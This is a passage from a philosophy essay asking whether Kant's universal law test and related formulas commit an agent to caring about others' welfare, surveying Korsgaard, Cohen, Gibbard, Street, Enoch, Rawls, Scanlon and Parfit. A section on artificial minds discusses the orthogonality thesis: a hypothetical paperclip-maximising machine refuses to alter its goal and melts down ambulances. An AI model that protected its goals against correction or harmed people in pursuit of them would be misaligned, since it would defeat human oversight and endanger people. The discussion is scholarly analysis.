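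This is a good description of how most people respond to one another, but it may not show that reasons must be shared. By Korsgaard's own account, Wittgenstein's argument allows me to have a personal language as long as I could in principle teach it to someone else. The parallel conclusion is that I must be able to explain my reasons to others, but they could still be reasons only for me. Two bidders at an auction can each fully understand why the other wants a painting without having any reason to let the other have it. Korsgaard could reply that each does have some reason to give way, but that it is outweighed. That is possible, but understanding the other bidder doesn't seem to require having such a reason.

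The argument about the tormentor also depends on resentment. An agent might expect to dislike being tormented, and to fight back, without thinking that its attacker had any obligation to stop. It would then not be claiming anything from others that it had to grant them too.

### The Mafioso

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford, responded to Korsgaard with the example of an idealised Mafioso. He sees no reason to relieve suffering just because it is suffering, or to keep promises just because they are promises. He lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires something hideous, he may be tempted to run away, but he forces himself to do it because he could not otherwise live with himself. Cohen argues that if obligations come from practical identities, the Mafioso is obligated to do even the hideous things his code requires.

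Korsgaard accepts much of this. She says that the Mafioso's code binds him in a real sense, and that it would be too easy to deny this just because his obligations are immoral. But in her view he also has a deeper obligation to give up being a Mafioso. The rule of reflection is to keep asking until no further question is left. If he followed it, he would find that his identity as a Mafioso depends on the value of his humanity, and that he cannot reconcile that value with his way of life.

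*Deep Reflection* defends this reply and attributes immoral action to inadequate reflection. *The Mafioso Case* (2009) goes further and argues that immoralists are not fully autonomous agents, because proper practical reflection requires relating to others as having equal standing. But if proper reflection is defined to include equal standing, the argument assumes its conclusion. Korsgaard had insisted that Kant could not build morality into his account of rationality. Her reply to Cohen does not build it in either, but it succeeds only if her earlier arguments about humanity and shared reasons do. Otherwise, the Mafioso could reflect for as long as he liked and still keep his code.

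Cohen also denied that principled identities must take priority over particular ones, such as his own as a Jew and as a Fellow of All Souls College. Downing, in *A Sellarsian ‘Self’ & Kantian Sources of Obligations*, answers that being a free agent is different because nobody can do without that identity. A violinist cannot choose to practise unless she is also a free agent, so if her identities conflict, that one must take priority. Choosing does require free agency, but this agency need not conflict with a person's other identities, since the Mafioso exercises his when he decides to obey the code.

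In *Self to Self*, Velleman offers what he calls a "concessive" Kantianism, and he thinks Korsgaard comes close to it. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a man who treats his wife badly and does not care. An orthodox Kantian would say that the man has reasons to be nicer and irrationally fails to respond to them. Velleman concedes that the man may have no such reasons, but thinks it is still irrational to be that sort of person. Something keeps the man in the marriage while something else makes him hostile to his wife, and these conflicting commitments interfere with his practical reasoning. He can be at fault for this because he can change his life.

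This is an attractive account of people with divided lives, who are probably the majority. But it gives us grounds to criticise the Mafioso only if he has a commitment that conflicts with his code. Defenders of the orthodox view have to show that such a commitment comes with being an agent. In *A Law of One's Own*, O'Shea argues that Korsgaard cannot adequately justify the resources agents would use to criticise their own identities, and that this leaves an unresolved tension in her theory between rigorism and voluntarism.

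### Coherent eccentrics

Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, replied to Korsgaard's lectures with a purer example than the Mafioso. His ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, aims solely to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has no other commitment that could conflict with this aim. He appears to pass the universal law test for the same reason as the fanatic, provided he does not mind being a victim himself. If everyone acted on his maxim, there would be far more suffering, which is what he wants.

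Korsgaard's theory of pain gives the best Kantian reply to this example. She holds that to be in pain is to perceive a reason to change one's condition, and that to pity someone is to perceive that person's reason. Caligula has to understand his victims' pain to produce it, so he cannot claim that their reasons mean nothing to him. But he can say that he understands them as their reasons, not his. A skilled torturer probably understands his victims' reasons better than most people do, and he does not seem confused.

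Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes several consistent agents with strange values, whom she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics". The title refers to a man Parfit invented, who cares about pain in the ordinary way unless it will happen on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, although he knows exactly how much it will hurt and that he will be the one in pain. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. Street argues that it seems irrational to us because we picture an ordinary person making a mistake. If we describe a coherent person with this attitude in detail, he seems more like a visitor from another planet, and it is no longer clear what his mistake is. She concludes that what an agent has reason to do depends on the values it starts from.

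A Kantian can fairly object that describing Caligula as coherent does not prove that he is. I can imagine a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, even though no such number exists, and Caligula may likewise contradict himself in a way that no one has yet noticed. However, mathematicians can show exactly why there is no largest prime. Kantians would need a comparable proof about Caligula, and the available arguments rely on the disputed claims that he must value his own humanity and that reasons are public.

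### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) raises a different problem. Even if Korsgaard is right that nobody counts as an agent without valuing humanity, Enoch says, somebody could reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", who does nearly everything agents do but lacks the aims that agency requires. Korsgaard compares a maxim to a house, whose parts must fit together to keep out the weather. A structure with no roof is a bad house by that standard, but this is no criticism of its builder if he wanted a courtyard.

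The usual reply is that agency is inescapable. To ask "Why should I be an agent?" is to ask for a reason, and only agents ask for reasons, so anyone who asks the question is already an agent. Velleman has also pursued a Kantian strategy for explaining the objectivity of morality, which *Symposium on How We Get Along* (Clark, Schapiro and colleagues, 2014) examines in connection with inescapability. Enoch objects to the inescapability reply, arguing that even if I could never stop playing chess, it would not follow that I had any reason to checkmate my opponent.

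The reply about inescapability seems to work against a sceptic who wants a reason. But a shmagent does not have to ask for one. It could make plans, carry them out, and check that everyone could act on its maxims, without taking part in the debate. If we refuse to call it an agent, Korsgaard's conclusion about agents will still be true, but it will not cover the kind of being we were asking about, so we cannot use it to predict how such a being would treat people.

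Philosophers have not settled this dispute, which now depends mainly on whether someone could fully understand another person's reasons, remain unmoved by them, and still be reasoning correctly. The example of Caligula makes this seem possible but does not prove it. The outcome matters less for the universal law test than one might expect, because both sides agree that consistency alone is not enough to commit an agent to valuing others. If Korsgaard is right, an agent must value others because reasons are public, not because it universalises its maxims.

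Even a successful argument might not establish a requirement to care about welfare. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (2016) examines what would follow if morality were based on the nature of agency. In one version it discusses, we must not interfere with other people's use of their rational capacities, and we must help them have those capacities. This would rule out a good deal of harm and require some help, though it would not obviously require anyone to make a lonely but perfectly rational person happier.

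### Artificial minds

People who study artificial intelligence have had much the same argument about machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. The standard example is a very intelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis. The weak version claims only that an agent with inhuman values is possible. The strong version adds that the agent need not be twisted or defective in any way, and that pursuing its goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal itself. To make this plausible, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. An agent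 that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without the payment.

He also explains why such an agent would not give up its goal on reflection. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he does not want people to die. Similarly, an agent that wants paperclips would refuse to make itself care about living beings, because it would then make fewer paperclips. The thesis is about which minds could exist, so it does not predict what people will build or imply that paperclips are as good as people.

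Some moral realists, who think there are objective truths about what is worth doing, doubt the thesis. They argue that a mind capable of mastering mathematics and physics would also discover that suffering is bad, and would then stop making paperclips. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a machine might learn all of human moral philosophy without using it to question its goal, but denies that this is obvious.

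The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays has no false beliefs, so making him cleverer would not obviously cure him. Reasoning can remove inconsistencies from a set of values, but several very different sets might be fully consistent, and an agent that started near the wrong one could reason perfectly and stay there. Realists may answer that reasoning can also reveal new moral truths, but the agent would still have to be moved by them. Yudkowsky notes that the orthogonality thesis contradicts the view that knowing what is right must motivate anyone who knows it. He adds that we could define "intelligent" to exclude agents with unreasonable goals, but that this would not make a paperclip maker any less powerful. Enoch's shmagent raises the same difficulty for definitions of agency.

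A different criticism, associated with the philosopher Nick Land, is that competition would favour minds that pursue intelligence itself and eliminate those that kept pursuing something as petty as paperclips. This may be a reason to doubt that humans will ever face a paperclip maximiser, but it does not make them any safer, because a mind devoted to becoming more intelligent need not care about them either.

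Kantians object that even pursuing paperclips involves accepting a rational requirement to take the means to one's ends. Kant saw no puzzle about how such requirements could move us, because he thought they drew on desires we already have. Korsgaard argues in *How We Can Be Free* that this rests on a mistake about hypothetical imperatives. If she is right, the paperclip maker's efficiency needs explaining as well as its morality. But a system can take effective means to a goal without regarding this as a requirement, so the orthogonality thesis could still be true of it.

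David Chalmers applied the two philosophical traditions to machines in *The Singularity* (2010). On a Humean view, named after David Hume, a system could have any values, however intelligent and rational it was, whereas on a Kantian view rationality constrains values. Chalmers suggests that if greater intelligence also brings greater rationality, rapid growth in machine intelligence might bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting systems would presumably be benevolent.

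A consistent agent can pass the universal law test without caring about human welfare. Suppose a machine wants there to be as many paperclips as possible and acts only on maxims that pass the test. It will not borrow money for wire on a false promise, because that maxim fails. But its maxim of turning whatever metal it finds into paperclips passes. If everyone did the same, there would be even more paperclips, and the machine has no objection to a law under which others would melt it down too.

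## Do Kant's other formulas supply the missing concern?

A machine that turns all the metal it finds into paperclips can pass the universal law test even if it melts down ambulances. Many Kantians would say that the machine violates Kant's Formula of Humanity, another principle in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*. The formula requires us to use humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". Kant claims that it expresses the same law as the universal law test. If that is true, universalisability may require concern for people.

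### Using people and furthering their ends

Kant uses "humanity" to mean rational nature, not the human species. An editor's note explains it as the capacity to set ends, use means to them and organise them into a whole called happiness. Kant holds that rational beings exist as ends in themselves and have dignity, while things have only a price. Anything with a price has an equivalent that can replace it, but a person has none.

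The formula allows people to use one another as means, but not *merely* as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a taxi driver. A passenger may use the driver's skills if he treats the driver in a way the driver could consent to, for instance by paying the agreed fare. The man who borrows money on a false promise does not treat his lender this way. Kant argues that the lender cannot possibly agree to what the borrower is doing to him, and so cannot share the end of the action. This argument does not depend on what would happen if everyone made false promises, so it also condemns the saboteur who makes them to destroy trust.

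The ban on using people merely as means doesn't cover harming people without using them. An avenger who only wants his victim dead doesn't use him for anything. The mother who kills a crying child so she can sleep is removing an obstacle, and so are the shell collectors who clear a village off their beach. All of them violate the other half of the formula, which requires them always to treat people as ends.

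An end is usually something we try to bring about, like losing weight, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other senses in Kant. An end can be something we must not act against, as in Korsgaard's example of a person whose end of self-preservation is a reason not to pick fights with mobsters. It can also be something we develop or further, as when someone's end is to become a pianist. Humanity is an end in both senses, so killing acts against it and never helping anyone fails to further it.

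Kant makes the point about helping when he returns to the comfortable man who ignores other people's distress. He says humanity could survive if nobody contributed to anyone else's happiness but nobody deliberately took anything from it. These people would agree only negatively with humanity as an end. Another person's ends must also be mine, as far as possible, if the idea that he is an end in himself is to have its full effect on me.

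Unlike Kant's earlier argument against indifference, this one does not rely on the agent's possible need for help, so it applies to agents who are self-sufficient or who would rather suffer than accept a favour. The table compares the two principles, using the practical reading of the universal law test for the first four cases.

| Conduct | Universal law test | Formula of Humanity |
|---|---|---|
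| A false promise to get a loan | Fails | Fails |
| A false promise to destroy trust in promises | Passes | Fails |
| Killing for revenge | Passes | Fails |
| A false promise to a slave trader, to free a captive | Fails | Fails, if we apply it as Kant applies it to the borrower |
| A self-sufficient agent's policy of never helping | Passes | Fails |

The formula does not correct every unwelcome verdict. It leaves the verdict in the fourth case unchanged, because the slave trader cannot agree to being cheated any more than an honest lender can.

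### The happiness of others

*The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, the part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* on virtue, appeared twelve years after the *Groundwork*. In it, Kant says that everyone has a duty to adopt two ends: one's own perfection and the happiness of others. He argues that these cannot be switched to one's own happiness and the perfection of others. Everyone inevitably wants his own happiness, so nobody can have a duty to want it. And nobody can make another person perfect, because a person's perfection consists in setting his own ends by his own idea of duty.

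Kant is asking here for the strongest grade of concern, in which other people's welfare is a final end. He says nobody else can force me to have an end. An employer can make me carry a parcel but can't make me care whether it arrives. Only I can require this of myself. Kant also says explicitly that it is not enough to avoid using people merely as means, because someone could avoid using them that way and still be indifferent to them.

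Kant gives a general argument that some ends must be duties. Every free action has an end. If no end were itself a duty, we would have reason to adopt each end only as a means to another, and there would be no categorical imperative. This argument seems weak. Traffic laws bind all drivers without setting their destinations, and a categorical imperative could likewise restrict how agents pursue ends that they choose for themselves. Even a successful argument of this kind would show only that some end is obligatory, and that end might be one's own perfection.

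Kant's later, more detailed argument for concern for others' happiness relies on each person's wish for help when in need. A self-sufficient agent has no such wish, so this argument covers fewer agents than the *Groundwork*'s appeal to humanity.

Kant's supreme principle of virtue is to act on a maxim whose ends everyone could have as a universal law. Taken literally, this permits ends but requires none. Everyone could have the end of building clocks, for example, at least alongside other ends. Kant seems to recognise the problem, because he calls fitness for universal legislation "only a negative principle" and asks how there can be any further law for our maxims. He answers that the notion of an end which is also a duty provides one. He adds that the principle of ethics cannot be proved, although pure practical reason can justify it. On his own account, then, the duty to care about others'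 happiness needs something more than the requirement that maxims be universalisable.

### One law or several?

This is hard to reconcile with the *Groundwork*, where Kant calls his principles "only so many formulas of precisely the same law". He says that the later versions bring the law closer to feeling, and he recommends the universal law version for strict moral judgment. He argues that the versions are the same because, if I may use means only on maxims that could be laws for every rational being, I am already treating rational beings as the limit on my use of all means.

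Kant also gives a formula of autonomy, on which the will of every rational being makes universal law, and a formula of a realm of ends, in which such beings live under common laws. These formulas describe the community that moral agents should have in mind. But Kant presents the realm of ends as a combination of the two earlier ideas, so it does not seem to give agents a new reason to care about anyone.

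"The same law" could mean that the formulas have the same meaning, that each follows logically from the others, or only that they produce the same duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers all three and finds the last the most straightforward interpretation, since Kant uses the same four examples for both formulas. But the cases in the table count against it. A Kantian could reply that the practical reading misinterprets the universal law test and that a better reading would forbid revenge. That may be so, but the self-sufficient agent's policy of never helping is a problem on every reading, unless we add a claim about what the agent must will.

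Allen Wood, who translated and annotated the *Groundwork* in English, thinks that the Formula of Humanity adds a substantive value, the worth of rational nature, which gives agents a reason to obey moral laws at all. Kant's text offers some support. He writes that only something whose existence had absolute worth could ground a categorical imperative, and then claims that rational beings have such worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that deriving the universal law formula from the Formula of Humanity would require the substantive claim that humanity is absolutely valuable.

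If Wood is right, the Formula of Humanity supplies the missing concern for human welfare, but as an additional premise. An agent that accepted only the universal law test would still need a reason to accept the Formula of Humanity.

### Tracing value to its source

Korsgaard and Wood have both offered such a reason, which philosophers call the regress argument. Korsgaard's later argument from practical identity has a similar structure.

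Suppose a woman rationally chooses to learn the cello, and so takes learning it to be good. It does not seem good in itself, because it would have no worth if nobody wanted to play or listen to music. Its goodness therefore depends on a condition, which may in turn depend on another. According to the argument, we eventually reach the woman's own power of rational choice, which makes her ends good and needs nothing else to make it good. She must therefore regard this power as unconditionally valuable. Since other people's ends are good for the same reason, she must value the power of rational choice in them too.

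Rae Langton objected, in *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007), that something can give value to other things without having that value itself. A whetstone makes knives sharp, but it isn't sharp. Similarly, the woman's choice might make learning the cello good without being good itself. The objection seems logically correct, so the argument needs a further premise about value in particular.

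A defender could say that relying on someone's choices involves respecting their authority. If I accept a doctor's advice because she gave it, I must think well of her judgment. But I can trust a thermometer without treating it as an end in itself, so the defender's point gives the woman a reason to rely on her power of choice and perhaps to look after it, but not to regard it as inviolable. The last step also faces the objection to Korsgaard's later argument, that other people's power of choice might give reasons only to them.

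Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that the regress leads to happiness or the good will rather than to humanity, depending on whether we seek the source of value or its condition. Happiness is the source of useful things' value, because we want them for its sake. The condition on which everything else is good is the good will, which Kant calls the only thing good without limitation. The good will differs from humanity, since a person with a bad will is still a rational being.

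### Who counts as everyone?

Bader thinks Kant never meant dignity to be a value. For Kant, the good is what we should bring about, such as happiness or a good will, whereas people already exist. Kant also holds that the moral law comes first and determines what is morally good, so a value could not be the law's foundation.

Bader proposes instead that dignity is a status. The universal law test requires a maxim to hold for everyone, but "everyone" has no definite meaning until we know which beings it covers. Bader argues that dignity determines which beings these are. The same treatment, on the same maxim, can therefore be permissible towards a thing but wrong towards a person, because the agent must treat the person in a way that the person could treat the agent in return.

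On this proposal, the formulas express one law. The universal law formula gives the form a maxim must have, and the Formula of Humanity specifies whom the agent must include when checking that form. Bader denies that the second formula contains separate requirements to avoid using people and to further their ends. Both follow from making exceptions to rules that we cannot universalise. For example, if my rule is to take whatever I want, I must sometimes refrain from taking, and if my rule is never to interrupt my work for a stranger, I must sometimes interrupt it.

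This would correct one of the shell collectors' mistakes. They could not decide that only collectors count, because the villagers can act morally and therefore belong to the group. But the Formula of Humanity would no longer help with the self-sufficient agent. That agent must make an exception to its rule of never helping only if it cannot will that everyone follow the rule, and it can, even when "everyone" includes every human being. Bader's interpretation makes sense of Kant's claim that there is only one law, but it loses the extra concern that made the Formula of Humanity attractive.

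### What the formula secures

In the rest of this section, I read the formula as most Kantians do, as a requirement both to respect people and to further their ends. It puts protecting people's power to choose ahead of protecting their happiness. If a reliable forecaster told me that a friend would be happier in another career, I still would not be allowed to lie to her to get her to switch. Kant thinks the lie would wrong her even if she later thanked me.

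Kant defines happiness as satisfaction with one's condition, and when we promote other people's happiness, he leaves them to decide what belongs to it. We may help a man who loves mountaineering to buy boots, even if he would probably live longer with a safer hobby. But we need only promote permitted ends, so we have no duty to help a swindler find victims. We may also decline to provide things that we do not regard as part of someone's happiness, unless he has a right to them. Kant also praises the "bitter merit" of promoting people's true welfare when they fail to recognise it and are ungrateful. It isn't clear how this fits with letting them decide, but respect for their choices seems to be the general rule.

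It is harder to determine how much help Kant requires. In the *Groundwork*, he says that everyone should try to further others' ends "as much as he can". In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that a person must sacrifice part of his own welfare without hope of return, but that nobody can set definite limits to how much. He argues that a law requiring people to give up their own true needs for others' happiness would contradict itself. Elsewhere in the book, he adds that a person should not give away so much that he needs charity himself.

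Kant calls this room for judgment "latitude". It allows us only to limit one duty by another, as when someone does less for his neighbours because he is caring for his parents, not to make exceptions whenever we like. If we took this strictly, almost everyone would have to spend their free time helping others. Many readers think that Kant cannot have intended anything so demanding, but the more room they leave for an agent's own projects, the less concern for others' welfare the formula guarantees.

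### The honest watchmaker

Suppose a rich watchmaker cares most about building accurate clocks. She tells her customers the truth, pays her staff what she promised, and has never threatened anyone. She gives £10 a year to a hospital out of an income of £200,000.

The watchmaker has not used anyone merely as a means. If she has failed in a duty, it is the duty to further other people's ends, and Kant treats failures of this kind leniently. He gives fulfilling such a duty a value of +*a*, merely failing to fulfil it a value of 0, and vice a value of −*a*. Failure becomes vice only when someone makes it a principle not to do the duty. The watchmaker gives something, so she has no such principle and seems to score about 0, which means that she lacks virtue but has done nothing Kant would call a crime or a vice.

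She might even defend herself on Kantian grounds. Clockmaking is not a duty, but developing one's talents is, and Kant allows one duty to limit another. Most ambitious people could easily describe their work this way. A Kantian can answer that a woman who had other people's happiness as an end would not let a slightly better escapement outweigh it every time. This is surely true, but it is a judgment about her character, and we can't work out from it how much she should have given.

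Her reason for giving the £10 matters most. If she gives it only to satisfy a rule, the patients' happiness is still not one of her ends, and giving £10,000 for the same reason would not change this. The Formula of Humanity can therefore give grounds for criticising her that the universal law test could not, but this criticism may help the hospital very little.

Suppose a customer collapses in the watchmaker's shop. If latitude allowed the watchmaker to choose freely when to help, she could carry on working and help somebody else months later. *A Funeral March for Those Drowning in Shallow Ponds?* rejects this interpretation of Kant. Its title recalls Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom any passer-by could easily save. The article argues that distress and emergencies are part of what establishes the duty of beneficence, so they should also guide how we apply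 it. On this view, the watchmaker must call an ambulance immediately. This seems much closer to ordinary moral judgment, although most people in need are not having an emergency in front of someone who can help.

Kant might have judged the watchmaker's fortune more strictly than her donations. In his discussion of beneficence, he says that the rich can often afford to be generous only because unjust government has favoured them and made others poor, and he asks whether their help then counts as beneficence at all. If the watchmaker's wealth came from such injustice, she may owe much of it to others as a matter of right, however honestly she has run her shop. She would have no latitude about paying that debt, but we would need a theory of justice to calculate it.

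### People without developed reason

A guarantee of concern for human welfare should cover every human being, but the Formula of Humanity protects rational nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone can have the capacities this requires without having developed or exercised them, so the formula covers nearly all young children, people who are asleep or in a coma, and virtually everyone with Down syndrome or autism. But it seems to exclude infants born without most of the brain, people in a persistent vegetative state, and others with the most severe cognitive disabilities.

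Bader's interpretation may exclude more people. He argues that dignity requires the capacity to act morally, and he cites Kant's remark that the ability to set ends gives a human being only the outer value of usefulness. A man who could plan his day and enjoy it, but could never understand a moral reason, would then fall outside the group over which maxims must be universalisable. A being that could pursue goals but could not act from respect for the moral law would have no dignity, and the law would not bind it either.

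Wood accepts that some human beings are not persons in Kant's strict sense, but he argues that respect for rational nature should extend to beings who have parts of it, once had it, or may come to have it. Someone with advanced dementia would qualify on more than one of these grounds. This extension is humane and fits how people often treat the dying. However, it gives a weaker claim to an infant who will never develop reason, even though she can suffer.

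Kantians have also suggested indirect reasons for caring for such people. Cruelty towards them may make us crueller to others, and looking after them is a kindness to their families. These reasons are true, but they would protect an orphan less than a child with loving parents. Korsgaard's advice to be cautious is more useful. It is difficult to tell whether somebody entirely lacks the relevant capacities, so we should treat each human being as having them unless there is very strong evidence that they don't.

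In her later work, Korsgaard extends the principle. She argues that when I pursue something because it is good for me, I assume that what is good for me matters. Many of these things, such as food and relief from pain, are good for me because I am an animal, and would be good for me even if I could not reason. She concludes that valuing myself as an end commits me to valuing all human beings and other animals as ends. If she is right, the formula protects the suffering infant directly. However, her argument faces the same objections as the regress argument.

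Others have tried to include every human being without changing what the formula protects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patrick Kain argues that on Kant's own theories of biology and psychology, all human beings necessarily have the features of moral personhood. Oliver Sensen argues that respect for all human beings is part of rational agency and does not depend on any feature of the people we respect. Kain's solution depends on eighteenth-century biology that few people would now accept. Sensen's avoids that problem, but he has to explain why a rational agent should respect human beings in particular.

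### Should we maximise what the formula values?

David Cummiskey argues in *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996) that Kantians should require much more concern for welfare than they usually do. He accepts that rational nature has unconditional value and that happiness is valuable too, and asks why a rational agent shouldn't bring about as much of both as possible. On his two-level theory, we should first promote the conditions people need to live and act as rational beings, and then their happiness.

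This theory would require the watchmaker to give far more, but it could also require her to kill one innocent person if that were the only way to save five. Cummiskey denies that this would treat the victim merely as a means, because the decision gives the victim's humanity the same weight as everyone else's.

The standard Kantian reply is that dignity has no equivalent, so we cannot add up the dignity of five people and weigh it against the dignity of one. Cummiskey can answer that Kant's contrast between dignity and price only rules out exchanging people for things, and does not show that saving five people is no better than saving one. Bader, who rejects Cummiskey's conclusion, makes much the same point against Kantians who base morality on the value of humanity. Calling that value infinite would rule out trading people for mere things, but not trading them for other people.

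Many Kantians therefore say that we should respect some values rather than promote them. For example, someone who values friendship does not betray a friend to make two other people friends. Kant's text supports this reply, since he describes an end in itself as something we must never act against, not something to produce. Bader quotes Robert Nozick's remark that if Kant had wanted us to promote the value, he would have written, "So act as to minimize the use of humanity simply as a means".

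Bader thinks that this reply creates a new problem, because beneficence requires us to promote something, and a single value cannot require both respect and promotion. But it seems that a single value can require both. Because a father values his daughter, he will refuse to harm her and will also try to make her happy. Kantians can say the same about strangers, though we feel less affection for them and have much more latitude in how we help them.

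If they are right, the formula protects the one person from being killed and requires us to help the other five only by permissible means. If Cummiskey is right, the formula secures more welfare overall but gives each individual less protection. On both views, the agent must already accept that people matter as ends.

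## Can a revised universal test build in everyone's interests?

Cummiskey and his critics disagree about how to treat people as ends, but both assume an agent who already accepts that people matter. Several philosophers have instead tried to build people's interests into the universal test. They keep Kant's idea that a moral principle must be fit for everyone to follow, but change who does the willing, what the choosers know, or what gives someone a reason to reject a principle.

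Kant's comfortable man is a useful case for all of these tests. His maxim is to help nobody unless doing so serves his own purposes, and a self-sufficient agent can will this as a universal law.

### Choosing as someone with human needs

John Rawls (1921–2002), an American political philosopher, set out his version of Kant's test in *Themes in Kant's Moral Philosophy* (1989). The agent first turns their maxim into a law of nature, as the borrower did with his false promise. They then add this law to the existing laws of nature and work out what society would be like once the effects had settled. Finally, the agent asks whether they could will that society and still intend to act on their maxim there.

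Rawls noticed that a law of mutual aid can also conflict with what the agent wants, as when a stranger's car breaks down just as the agent is leaving for the theatre. If every such conflict counted as a contradiction in the will, the test would reject mutual aid as well as indifference. Rawls therefore tells the agent to compare the two societies by considering only the agent's "true human needs", which people must meet to enjoy their lives. The procedure assumes that everyone has the same true needs. Seeing a play is not one of them, but getting off a mountain road in winter might be, so the agent has to choose mutual aid.

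Rawls also requires the agent to ignore people's particular features, including its own, and the specific content of everyone's final ends. It must reason as if it did not know what place it would have in the new society. So Sidgwick's strong man can't appeal to his strength, and the man who hates favours can't appeal to his pride. Even a self-sufficient agent has to choose as if it could fall ill or go hungry, so its maxim of indifference fails.

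In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls had already used a similar idea to choose principles for a society's main institutions. The choosers stand behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their identity and circumstances from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that each of them must have concern for all, because each could turn out to be anyone. Someone who didn't know whether he was a landlord or a tenant would want a tenancy law that was fair to both, even if he cared only about himself.

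But the strong man does know that he is strong, and he can ask why he should reason as if he didn't. Bird-Pollan (2009), in *Rawls*, argues that Rawls relies heavily on Kant's claim that rationality requires reciprocity, but does not attempt Kant's proof that we are rational in this sense. A defender can reply that Rawls was not trying to convert people who reject fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he wanted to combine all the conditions we would accept, on reflection, as reasonable in our conduct towards one another. This is a good reply, but it means Rawls assumes concern for welfare at the start. The choosers protect human needs because Rawls tells them to count those needs and to imagine that they could be anybody.

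### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The people judging these principles know exactly who they are, and they want principles that others with the same aim could also accept.

In *Contractualism*, Suikkanen explains that we take the principles that could govern a certain kind of situation and imagine what each person's life would be like if people generally accepted each one. Anyone whose life would be worse under a principle has an objection to it. We then find the strongest objection any one person has to each principle. Nobody can reasonably reject the principle whose strongest objection is weakest, because every alternative would burden somebody more.

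Suppose people generally accept that they may ignore anyone in trouble. A man trapped on his roof by a flood then drowns. If they instead accept that they must help when it takes little sacrifice, someone with a boat loses an afternoon rescuing him. The man on the roof has a much stronger objection to the first principle than the boat owner has to the second, so the first fails. Scanlon arrives at a "Rescue Principle", on which it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if we can do so by a slight or even moderate sacrifice.

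This is a large improvement on Kant's argument, which worked only if the boat owner might want rescuing himself. Here the objection belongs to the man on the roof, so it doesn't matter whether the boat owner is self-sufficient. It also doesn't matter whether the man actually objects. Suikkanen points out that some people are so modest that they put up with bad treatment. They could still reasonably reject a principle that allowed it.

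Scanlon allows people to object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh one large one. In his example, equipment has fallen on Jones in a television transmitter room, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to help him is to interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. No viewer would lose more than fifteen minutes of football, so the broadcaster must help Jones however many viewers there are.

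The test can also be very demanding. Elizabeth Ashford argues that similar reasoning supports a principle requiring great sacrifices, such as giving away most of one's income, as long as the sacrifice is much less bad than what it prevents. The honest watchmaker who gives £10 a year to a hospital would have to give far more, since losing some clocks is much less bad for her than dying is for a patient. Scanlonians who want a more moderate result can say that a principle leaving someone no room for her own projects fails to respect her as a person, but the patient can reply that letting him die fails to respect him too.

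Many critics think the test is redundant. If people can reject my principles because they lead to vast inequality, Simon Blackburn asks, why doesn't the inequality already make the principles wrong? Brad Hooker adds that if only people who accept certain moral distinctions count as reasonable, those distinctions are "input to the contract, rather than its output". Parfit warned that Scanlon's formula could become a concealed tautology. If "wrong" just means "forbidden by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject", everyone can accept the formula, whatever their moral beliefs.

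Scanlon avoids direct circularity by not letting people reject a principle on the ground that it permits wrong acts. They have to cite something else about their own lives, such as being injured or losing the ability to rely on what others tell them. We find out what is wrong only by comparing these complaints. This comparison is useful, especially when people's interests conflict, but the procedure assumes from the start that an injury gives its victim a reason that others must weigh.

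It also assumes that the agent wants to be able to justify itself to other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this desire as part of being a moral agent, and notes that contractualists do not claim to demonstrate reasonableness from outside the moral point of view. A shell collector who felt no need to justify himself to the villagers would be missing something, but would not be contradicting himself.

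### What everyone could rationally will

Parfit thought that Kant's formula needed only modest repairs. In addition to dropping maxims, he proposed asking what *all* of us could rationally will, rather than what *each* of us could. This makes a great difference in the case of the fanatic who can will a law under which people like him kill Jews, because his victims must now be able to will it too. Parfit suggests that Kant assumed the change would make no difference. The repaired test is what Parfit calls the Kantian Contractualist Formula, which tells us to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept.

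People could rationally consent to some acts that they have no chance to agree to. Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, points out that most of us would vote for a law that coerces everyone, including ourselves, into paying taxes. People can therefore rationally consent to coercion, and he thinks the same is true of deception. The distinction between rational consent and a chance to agree gives a better answer to the case of the abolitionist who makes a false promise to a slave trader in order to free a captive. The trader has no chance to agree to the deception, but he could rationally consent to it if he has enough reason to want the captive to be free.

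The trader will probably say that he has no such reason, since he wants only money. Parfit's reply depends on his theory of reasons. In the 2004 version of *What we could rationally will*, he says the test must rest on facts about what is worth wanting, not on the agent's desires or self-interest. On this theory, everyone has reasons to care about everyone's well-being, whether or not they do. A rich man may have enough reason to will universal indifference, but a destitute woman does not, so indifference fails the formula. The rich man could also rationally will a principle of helping, because other people's needs give him a reason to accept the burden.

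Parfit then argues from this formula to rule consequentialism, the view that we should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. His argument in *On What Matters* goes roughly as follows:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
2. There are some "optimific" principles, whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
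3. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to will that everyone accept these principles.
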